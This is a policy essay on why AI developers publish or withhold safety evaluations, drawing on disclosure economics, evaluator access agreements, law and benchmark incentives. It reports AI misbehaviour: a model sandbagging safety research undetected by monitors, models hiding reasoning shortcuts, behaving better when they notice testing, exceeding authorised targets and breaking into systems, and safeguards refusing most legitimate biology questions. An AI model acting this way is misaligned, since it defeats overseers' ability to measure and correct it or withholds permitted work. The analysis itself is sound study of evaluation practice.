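People who choose models may pay little attention to rankings. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them PhD students. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview, and seven chose models mainly on other people's advice. Participants generally distrusted rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Seven wanted leaderboards to include costs.

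Eight researchers, recruited mainly through one Canadian university, aren't representative of companies that spend millions on AI. Because personal advice matters, leaderboards may also have an indirect effect, since the colleague who recommends a model may have seen it at the top of one.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found in data from Arena and OpenRouter that more models were competing near the top and use was spreading across more developers. If most customers simply followed the leader, use should have become concentrated on the first-place model instead. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind, but each kept some strengths of its own. A customer who wants a coding model may therefore follow the coding ranking rather than the overall one.

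More competition near the top may increase the pressure to chase scores even as the ranking becomes less useful to customers. Raman and colleagues describe developers as investing to win as many head-to-head contests as possible. On Arena's scale, ten extra points raise a model's chance of beating an equally rated opponent by 1.4 percentage points, but raise its chance against an opponent 400 points ahead by only 0.5 percentage points. A developer with close competitors therefore gets more wins from the same improvement. But Raman and colleagues are assuming that developers want wins, and that assumption isn't evidence that wins bring in money.

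Developers don't rely on capability scores alone. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it also made it 75% cheaper to reuse information the model had already processed and added safeguards for business customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could become the standard way to launch a model, because greater intelligence alone no longer satisfies customers.

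When several models are about equally good, luck largely decides which comes first. Researchers could use this winner's curse to test the effect of rank more directly. They could collect many such cases and check whether first-place models gained more customers than those just behind them. Because the models would be about equally good on average, any consistent difference would probably come from rank. The study would need sales figures that developers rarely publish.

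### Why a safety score seldom makes the headline

A developer needs competitors' scores to announce that its model beat theirs, but developers rarely report the same safety tests, as the AI Index tables showed. Only one alignment row in the Astra announcement included competitors, and OpenAI used it to claim that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other leading model it tested. But OpenAI had built the test itself, chosen tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour, and left out protections that its customers normally have, so a competitor could easily dispute the result. Public safety rankings from outside organisations may make such comparisons more credible.

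Safety results are also harder to present as achievements. Astra tried to get around restrictions in 19% of one set of tests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 64%, but a customer who sees only the 19% may wonder why the model tried at all. OpenAI's explanation is too long for a headline: the stakes in these tests were mostly low, and the tests left out safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts.

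A good safety score can also mislead in a way that a good mathematics score can't, because a model that realises it is being tested can behave better than usual but can't solve a problem beyond its ability. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. OpenAI reports Apollo's conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, a warning that an honest advertisement would have to include.

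Some safety measures make the product less convenient or lower its capability scores. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's additional checks could slow or stop legitimate work. It also reported no scores for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on three biology and chemistry benchmarks because Anthropic's safeguards caused the models to refuse most of the questions. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards, it advertised a large drop in false positives.

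OpenAI did put one safety result near the top of the Astra announcement. When a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI had built the test after its models broke into Hugging Face, so it had a reputation to repair. It also presented Astra's alignment as a reason to delegate work with more confidence, which benefits paying customers. OpenAI left the virology results, which mainly concern the safety of people who aren't customers, in the system card.

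## Why a developer may avoid or withhold an unflattering safety test

OpenAI left Astra's virology results out of its announcement but published them in the system card. It could instead have withheld them entirely or never run the test. Premise 4 is that fear of adverse results pushes developers towards one of those two choices. Economists worked out much of the relevant theory in the 1980s, for sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. In that theory, whether a seller discloses what it knows depends mainly on what buyers conclude when it publishes nothing.

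### Three ways to avoid publishing a bad result

A developer that doesn't test has no bad result to explain. If it does test, it may be unable to keep a bad result private or ignore it. A court can ask what the company knew before an accident, and the company's own rules can require an expensive delay, as they did with OpenAI's Astra.

A developer that tests without publishing can still fix the faults it finds, but outsiders can't tell it from one that never looked.

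A developer that publishes selectively can mislead people with true statements. Suppose it runs five tests whose scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and publishes only the best. The published score will average 0.83, although all five scores average 0.5. Readers who think there was only one test will take the published score at face value. Knowing there were five would let them correct for the selection. If the published score is 0.8, for example, the other four should average about 0.4. A list of all the tests a developer ran is therefore useful even without the results.

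### Why silence should look like bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers gain nothing by hiding poor quality. They assumed that every seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost, and that sellers can stay silent but can't lie. They also assumed that buyers know this and pay what they expect the product to be worth.

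If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 and every seller stays silent, buyers will pay the average, 0.5. Sellers with quality above 0.5 would then get a better price by disclosing it. Once they do, buyers realise that the remaining sellers' quality is between 0 and 0.5, and pay them only 0.25. Sellers with quality between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by disclosing, so the price paid to silent sellers falls to 0.125. That price keeps halving until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose.

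Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI, governments wouldn't need to make developers publish safety results, because customers would treat a missing score as the worst possible one.

When buyers treat silence as a sign of bad news, sellers have a reason to disclose even poor results, a process called unravelling. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops before sellers disclose their worst results if buyers don't know whether the seller has any information. A developer that hasn't tested its model can't easily prove that it hasn't, so a developer with a bad result can pass for one that hasn't tested.

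Suppose half of all developers have tested their models, and those that score below some threshold t stay silent. A buyer who sees no result may be dealing with an untested developer, whose quality averages 0.5, or with one that tested and scored below t, whose quality averages t/2. Untested developers make up 1/2 of the total and silent tested ones make up t/2, so the price of a silent developer's model is

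(1/2 · 1/2 + t/2 · t/2) / (1/2 + t/2).

A developer that scored exactly t gets the same price whether it publishes or not, so this price must equal t. That simplifies to

t² + 2t − 1 = 0, which gives t = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

Out of 100 developers, 50 haven't tested, 21 have tested and are hiding the result, and 29 have published theirs. Buyers pay 0.41 to each of the 71 that publish nothing, not much less than the 0.5 they would pay if nobody had tested.

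If a share p of developers has tested, the threshold is √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Share of developers that tested | Score below which they stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

When testing is rare, a developer loses almost nothing by publishing no safety results, so a market with little disclosure can stay that way. In a market like the one SemiAnalysis surveyed, where 3.6% of models had safety results tied to them, buyers have little reason to single out one silent developer. A developer loses much more by staying silent when testing is nearly universal, although a few of the worst developers still do.

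### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that making developers publish every test result to prevent withholding can backfire if they remain free not to test.

In the example with half of developers tested, a developer deciding whether to test has a 41% chance of scoring below the threshold. In that case it stays silent and gets 0.41. Otherwise it publishes a score that averages 0.71. Its expected price is

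0.41 · 0.41 + 0.59 · 0.71 ≈ 0.59,

compared with 0.41 if it doesn't test. Testing is worth 0.17 to the developer after rounding, because it can publish good news and hide bad news.

Now suppose the law requires developers to publish every result. Buyers then know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they pay it the average price, 0.5. A developer that tests can also expect 0.5 on average. Because testing doesn't raise the expected price, any cost is enough to deter it.

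The calculation leaves out the value of fixing what a test finds, which may be large enough to justify testing. It also assumes that developers care only about the average price. The same problem would arise if developers had to announce only whether they had tested, because a developer known to have a result could no longer withhold it and pass as untested. Requiring developers to publish results works best when they are also required to test.

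### Buyers who don't notice what is missing

All these arguments assume that buyers think carefully about what a developer's silence means. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory experiment. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. The first player couldn't lie, so in theory the second player should guess 1 whenever the first stays silent.

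The first players mostly revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. When shown no number, the second players guessed too high, unless they had received repeated feedback on their mistakes. On average, the first players accurately predicted how others would guess, so it was sensible for them to withhold low numbers.

Cinema audiences seem to make the same mistake. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that films that studios withheld from critics before release earned more in American cinemas than comparable films that critics had seen. The advantage didn't extend to foreign markets or DVD sales, perhaps because reviews had appeared by then.

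Someone choosing an AI model rarely gets the repeated feedback that helped players in the laboratory. If a model has a small chance of helping with a serious crime, most customers will never see it happen. A company that buys AI for thousands of employees can more easily be sceptical, because it can ask the developer for a missing result and buy from another developer if the answer is unsatisfactory.

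### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to their models' effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

Much of this fall came from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team raised the standard for several indicators and added others. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four scored low (32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney). The average for the nine companies covered in both years fell from about 55 to about 49, or six points instead of 17. Even that comparison uses different indicators for the two years.

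Meta nevertheless lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while IBM and Writer improved under the stricter criteria. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%.

The index covers many subjects besides safety testing, so it isn't a measure of withheld safety tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but seldom give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its test questions.

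Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. Under full unravelling, each company would instead keep disclosing until it had nothing left that compared well with the rest. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which fits the idea that demanding buyers obtain more disclosure. Business customers may not be the cause, though, since Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, not to incentives across the industry.

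System cards vary just as much. In April 2025, Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about three weeks after people could first use the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In May, Anthropic published a card of about 120 pages for Claude Opus 4.

A system card's length is only a rough guide to candour, because a long card can still leave out the most damaging test. Readers also depend on the developer to report what outsiders found. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides which findings are relevant, and readers can't tell from the card how many it left out.

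### Developers that published bad news

Two recent publications are hard to reconcile with a simple version of premise 4. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, which made the model's misbehaviour harder to see. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

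OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company couldn't find the exact cause.

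Neither finding makes its developer look good, and OpenAI's concerned a model it was selling. But publishing them probably did little harm to either company. Google's result supported its existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and Google published it alongside better news, including that Gemini 4 Argon hadn't sabotaged safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to. OpenAI published two months after Astra went on sale, and few of its customers do safety research. Some OpenAI staff had already seen Astra abandon working solutions, so the finding might have become public anyway.

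The companies may have gained credibility too. Someone who has seen OpenAI publish an embarrassing result has more reason to believe its favourable ones. Publication also encourages outside researchers to look for the cause, at no cost to OpenAI. It helps other developers check their own models for the same fault as well, though that benefit goes mostly to them.

The two findings and the unflattering numbers in Astra's system card show that developers don't hide everything. But outsiders see only what gets published, so they can't tell how much developers hide. A developer would provide better evidence if it promised, before running a test, to publish the result, and then kept that promise when the result threatened a launch.

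### Who pays evaluators and who lets them in

Outside evaluators could publish what a developer would prefer to withhold, but most of them need something from the developer. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason to avoid offending future customers. METR avoids this by refusing AI companies' money. In an earlier fundraising post, it said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but it now turns those away if the donor works for a leading developer.

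This independence makes hiring harder, because METR recruits from the same small group of researchers as the developers and has to compete with their pay. It also doesn't remove every tie to the developers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

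Developers also control access to their unreleased models and internal records. They can refuse it altogether, limit what the evaluator sees, or control what it publishes afterwards. These are the terms of five recent arrangements:

| Evaluator and developer | What the developer can withhold | What the evaluator can publish anyway |
|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's misalignment report (October 2026) | Anything, including the whole review | Nothing guaranteed |
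| METR, assessing how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research (November 2026) | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic (from October 2026) | Information in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Its findings, which Anthropic can't veto |
| Transluce at OpenAI (from December 2026) | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | What access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions |
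| Apollo Research at OpenAI (from November 2026) | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and limited access affected the conclusions |

The review conducted under the weakest terms in the table was critical and had no redactions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked only for minor changes to wording and method. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report.

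METR had much more access when it studied Anthropic's research, but it was much less free to disclose what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

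The contrast suggests that the number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. An evaluator that sees a company's training data and unreleased models has many more secrets to reveal than one that reads only the company's report. A year earlier, METR (2025) reviewed another Anthropic report and judged the redactions justified on balance.

METR is allowed to say when important evidence is missing, which helps with the problem Dye described because readers no longer have to guess whether the developer is withholding something. But they still can't tell whether a redaction covers a commercial secret or an embarrassing fact. A developer can therefore pass off an embarrassing fact as a commercial secret, just as a developer that withholds a test result can pass for one that never ran the test.

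Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a possible example of selective publication. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that number, but it would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup was below two.

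The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy attached consequences to the pace of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could compare the two versions only because it had access to the private report.

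Governments may see no more than the public does. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted assessment. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism for its limits on access. In September, Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that evaluators can ask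 to speak to other employees.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes an employee's warning less useful when Apollo can't get the documents that would support it.

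These limits can determine what evaluators find and what they publish. Apollo warned in December that restricted access might leave it unable to tell whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect this, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report would embarrass OpenAI less than an adverse one, although Apollo can explain why it reached no conclusion.

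Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's restrictions. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, but it covers the lab's computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. The team will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. If that model behaved worse than the released ones, the public wouldn't learn this from Transluce. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so somebody with authority over the company would know.

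OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, under the terms it set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Needing time to fix a security flaw is a good reason for delay, since an immediate report could help attackers. But a delay can also keep a bad result unpublished during a launch, when journalists and customers are paying the most attention. Evaluators could make delays harder to exploit by publishing the date they first sent the developer their findings.

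Even a fully independent evaluator can't replace published evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of measuring whether humans could lose control of AI is too young for the public to rely on an auditor's verdict. Evaluators have no settled method for deciding whether a model would undermine its developer, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against established rules. Cotra is arguing against relying too heavily on organisations like METR, Cotra's own employer.

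### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to document the results. This requirement took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

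The results go mainly to regulators. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They have to publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored only slightly higher on transparency than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

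By Dye's reasoning, a duty to test should still encourage publication. If customers know that every covered developer has tested its model, they won't assume that a developer that publishes nothing ran no tests. This resembles the case in the bottom row of the earlier table. But it works only for customers who know about the duty and notice when a result is missing. It also works poorly if developers can choose among many tests, because customers won't know which results to look for.

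California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly regulates what developers publish. Developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of those assessments, their results and the role of any third-party evaluators. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, but the public doesn't see those summaries.

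The California law doesn't prescribe particular tests, so it is open to the problem that Matthews and Postlewaite identified. A developer that expects to have to publish a bad result can write a framework that omits the test. However, the framework is public, so critics can see when a company drops a test or promises less than its rivals. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a developer a reason not to publish only the reassuring parts of an assessment.

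Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must keep the unredacted version for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company in the group. A developer might tolerate that fine when a launch worth billions is at stake, though a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general could do more damage.

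A large developer that sells in both Europe and California has to test under European law and publish under Californian law. For catastrophic risks, this is close to the combination the theory recommends. The California law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But a developer that finds its chatbot often deceives ordinary users can usually withhold the result in California, and can avoid having a result by not running the test.

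## What academics gain from building benchmarks

No law requires academics to build tests, so how many they build depends partly on how much the work helps their careers. Premise 5 is that researchers get less credit for building a safety evaluation than for building a capability benchmark. The evidence doesn't show a clear penalty for publishing a safety test, but it suggests that researchers get little credit for maintaining either kind of test.

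### How a benchmark earns credit

Academics who build a benchmark usually get a publication, plus a citation each time another paper uses or discusses the benchmark. Benchmarks used to be hard to publish because machine-learning conferences mostly wanted new algorithms. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, and papers accepted to it appear in the same proceedings as the conference's other papers.

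The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). In 2024 it accepted 25.3% of them, compared with 25.8% in the main track. *Croissant Baker* (2026), a study of how researchers document datasets, counts 497 accepted papers for 2025, again about 25%. A benchmark paper therefore seems about as likely to be accepted as an algorithm paper. These figures combine safety and capability tests, so reviewers could still favour one kind over the other.

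A benchmark's citations come largely from researchers who need it to show that their new method works. *Position* (2026) examined abstracts from six major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that 20% to more than 50% of accepted papers, depending on the conference, mentioned state-of-the-art results. To claim such a result, researchers need a test on which others have already published scores, so established benchmarks have an advantage over new ones.

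Most benchmarks probably get little use. *AgentExpt* (2025) linked 108,825 research papers to 68,316 evaluation datasets and found about 326,700 uses, or almost five papers per dataset, though that average can hide large differences. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) looked at 152 papers on AI models for satellite images and similar data and found that they used 401 different benchmarks, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. A researcher who spends a year on a new test risks having few people use it, whether or not the test is about safety.

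### Citations for safety and capability tests

Raw citation counts favour older papers. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues) introduced MMLU, a capability benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, in September 2020. HarmBench, which tests compliance with harmful requests, came out in February 2024. If each had gained 100 citations a month, MMLU would have had 6,600 by March 2026 and HarmBench 2,500.

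Dividing citations by a paper's age doesn't fully correct for this, because far more people were writing AI papers in 2024 than in 2021. Comparing each paper with others from the same conference and year deals with both problems. Paper Digest, which ranks papers largely by citations, published such rankings in March 2026. The MMLU paper (Hendrycks and colleagues) placed fourth among papers from ICLR 2021, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) placed seventh among those from ICML 2024.

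| Test | Kind | Released | Measure of influence | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Capability | September 2020 | 4th at ICLR 2021 | Paper Digest, March 2026 |
| HarmBench | Safety | February 2024 | 7th at ICML 2024 | Paper Digest, March 2026 |
| AdvBench | Safety | July 2023 | More than 2,600 citations | Solanke, April 2026 |

The difference between fourth and seventh means little, especially since ICML 2024 accepted about three times as many papers as ICLR 2021. Four of MMLU's seven authors also worked on HarmBench. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because famous researchers tend to attract citations whatever they publish, but it also means HarmBench's success may not be a good guide to what an unknown researcher can expect.

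The third test in the table, AdvBench, consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, reports that AdvBench had more than 2,600 citations, although it had appeared only as a preprint, without peer review. That is about 80 citations a month since its release. But the paper that introduced AdvBench was mainly about a new way to get past models' refusals, and many of the citations may be for that attack rather than the benchmark.

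Citation counts are a reasonably good measure of credit, since employers and universities look at the same number, but a poor measure of use. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing, warns that researchers cite dataset papers without using the data, and that most citations in the field come from large reviews.

A better comparison would pair MMLU with RealToxicityPrompts, a safety test released in the same month. It would also pair SWE-bench with HarmBench or WMDP, since those three were released within about five months of one another. All the counts would need to come from one database on the same day. Even then, a few pairs would prove little. If both kinds of test earned equal credit, the capability test would still have the higher count in all of three independent pairs one time in eight. The chance of that result would fall below 5% only with five pairs.

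*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest relevant study of whether safety researchers lose citations by building benchmarks instead of doing other safety research. It compares 31 safety benchmarks with 382 other safety papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, all about jailbreaks, prompt injection or hallucination (a model's false statements). It uses citations per day since release to adjust for each paper's age, and it excludes self-citations.

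Citation rates did not differ significantly between benchmark papers and other papers. If we draw one of each at random, the benchmark paper has the higher citation rate about 56% of the time, ignoring ties. The uncertainty range is about 45% to 65%, so a small disadvantage for benchmarks is possible but a large one is unlikely. The average was usually higher for the other papers, presumably because a few of them were cited extremely often. Benchmarks had significantly more stars from users on GitHub, the website where researchers share code.

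This is evidence against a citation penalty within safety research, although 13 of the 31 benchmarks concern hallucination, which overlaps with ordinary accuracy. Chu and colleagues did not include capability benchmarks, so their result can't directly confirm or refute premise 5. They also found a strong correlation (0.71, where 1 is the maximum) between a benchmark's citation rate and the h-index of its most prominent author. A researcher has an h-index of 40 if 40 of their papers have at least 40 citations each. Prominent researchers may build better tests, or their tests may get more attention. Either way, a PhD student who builds a safety benchmark shouldn't expect the reception that HarmBench got.

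### Whether launch reports multiply citations

When a developer reports a benchmark score at a model launch, other researchers learn that the industry takes that benchmark seriously and may start using it. If this greatly increases citations, capability benchmarks would benefit most, because developers report them far more often than safety benchmarks.

Developers' launch reports can directly add only a small number of citations to a test. Even if all 29 models in the survey by Röttger and colleagues had come with a paper citing the same test, it would have gained only 29 citations. Many launch reports are also web pages, which citation databases may not count. A large increase in citations would have to come from researchers who copy the developers' choice of tests.

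AdvBench became widely cited without much of this help, since at most three of those 29 releases reported it. MMLU fits the claim better, since the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini all reported scores on it. But it was already well known by then, which may be why they reported it. Researchers could separate cause from effect by checking whether a benchmark's citations rise faster after it first appears in a launch report, compared with similar benchmarks that no developer has reported.

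### New tests and old ones

After a benchmark comes out, software changes, models improve, and users find errors in the questions. Someone has to deal with these problems to keep the test useful, but the work rarely produces a new paper. Suppose a test takes a year to build and two months a year to maintain. Maintaining it for three years takes six months, which is half the time its builder would need to create another test and get another publication.

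*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an early audit, found mediocre upkeep among 24 AI benchmarks. It scored each benchmark 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each of 46 criteria and treated an average of 10 as reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation, which covers matters such as working code. The maintenance criteria were undemanding, covering things like regular checks that the code still runs, a way for users to report problems, and a named contact. Implementation was the bigger weakness, and 17 of the 24 benchmarks had no easy script for reproducing their original results.

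MMLU got the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, got 11.0. Reuel and colleagues observed that developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. MMLU still ranked among the most influential papers of its year, which shows that a test can be widely cited even if it scores poorly on quality.

Chu and colleagues did a similar check for safety benchmarks in 2026. Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark's code for up to four hours, and the team counted the better result. Only 39% of the 31 benchmarks ran without changes. The usual problems were mismatched software versions and instructions that pointed to nonexistent folders.

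Changes to outside software caused some of the trouble. Of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories, 21 used OpenAI's programming library, which changed substantially in version 1.0. Six of the 21 had problems because they didn't specify which version they needed or mixed commands from before and after the change. The two testers repaired the failures differently, one by rewriting the commands and the other by adding a layer of code to translate them. Other researchers presumably make their own repairs too, so two papers that report scores on the same benchmark may have run slightly different tests.

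Chu and colleagues found no significant correlation between citations and either code quality or how actively the builders maintained the code, but benchmarks with code that ran had more citations than those with no public code. Builders who want citations therefore have a reason to release working code at publication but little reason to maintain it afterward. Even so, the builders of safety benchmarks updated their code more often than the researchers behind the other safety papers did, so some of them evidently do this work for reasons other than citations.

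In Solanke's catalogue, 137 of the 195 safety benchmarks (70%) had stale code repositories. Some may still be usable, because a fixed list of prompts doesn't always need updating. But safety prompts can quickly lose their value if developers train models to refuse those exact requests, and a test that nobody updates will then make models look safer than they are.

The problem extends beyond safety, and beyond AI. *From Papers to Progress* (2026), a study of software engineering research, argues that journals, hiring committees and funders reward new techniques over replication and shared infrastructure. NeurIPS reports that 84% of the papers its benchmark track accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets. That alone doesn't prove that reviewers prefer new tests, because few people may have submitted anything else. But some authors who were unhappy with the reviews complained that reviewers cared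 more about new methods than about practical impact.

NeurIPS has since renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" for 2026 and explicitly invited audits, reproductions and improvements of existing tests. A researcher who finds that a well-known safety test no longer works can now turn that finding into a NeurIPS paper. Routine repairs still won't qualify, so researchers gain more from discovering that a test is broken than from fixing it.

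Academic rules can also shorten a benchmark's useful life. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), a later audit known as BenchRisk, found that the vast majority of the benchmarks it scored did poorly on longevity, or how long their results stay informative. It attributes this mostly to academics' goals, since conferences strongly encourage them to publish their data so that others can reproduce the results. But once the data is public, developers can train on the questions. NeurIPS still required accepted papers in the 2026 track to make their datasets public, which is a problem for researchers who want to keep a test set private.

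*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that builders number each version of a test and plan from the start how they will retire it. These steps take little effort, but they don't provide anyone to do the continuing work. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) points out that researchers haven't agreed on who should maintain benchmarks or pay for the computing power to run them on new models.

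Companies with a commercial interest in a capability benchmark can fill this gap, as OpenAI did when it paid for the audit of FrontierMath. Tests of harm to third parties have fewer such sponsors. Even if academics neglect both kinds of test equally, safety tests may therefore end up in worse condition, because nobody else has a strong reason to repair them.

### Attention for striking results

Researchers also gain from press coverage, invitations and grants, which may go to different work from the kind that earns citations. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that the current environment favours dramatic findings about what models can do, for two reasons. Journalists and social media users want to hear about frightening new abilities, and developers benefit because a dangerous ability implies a powerful model.

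Evaluators gain little attention from the extra work needed to make propensity evaluations accurate. Whether a model deceives its users in 1% of cases or 50% matters a great deal for safety, but "model deceives its users" is almost as good a headline at 1%. Leicht also worries that people will learn to ignore alarming results if they keep appearing without affecting releases.

The Astra launch supports only part of this account, since OpenAI advertised the model's hacking score but not its virology score, which was at least as alarming. Perhaps developers promote dangerous abilities only when customers want to buy them.

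In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne guesses that exaggerated demonstrations attract more resources to the whole field than they misdirect. But the new money tends to go to whatever the demonstration was about, and funders may stop believing researchers who repeatedly overstate a danger. Exaggerated tests also make it harder to tell whether a remedy works, since researchers need to know how often a model really misbehaves before and after the remedy is applied.

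Neither essay offers data on attention or grants, so both accounts remain plausible conjectures. AdvBench and HarmBench, however, became widely cited partly because other researchers could use them to compare attacks and defences. The paper that introduced AdvBench also had a striking result, since its attack worked on several commercial chatbots.

### The case for building more safety benchmarks

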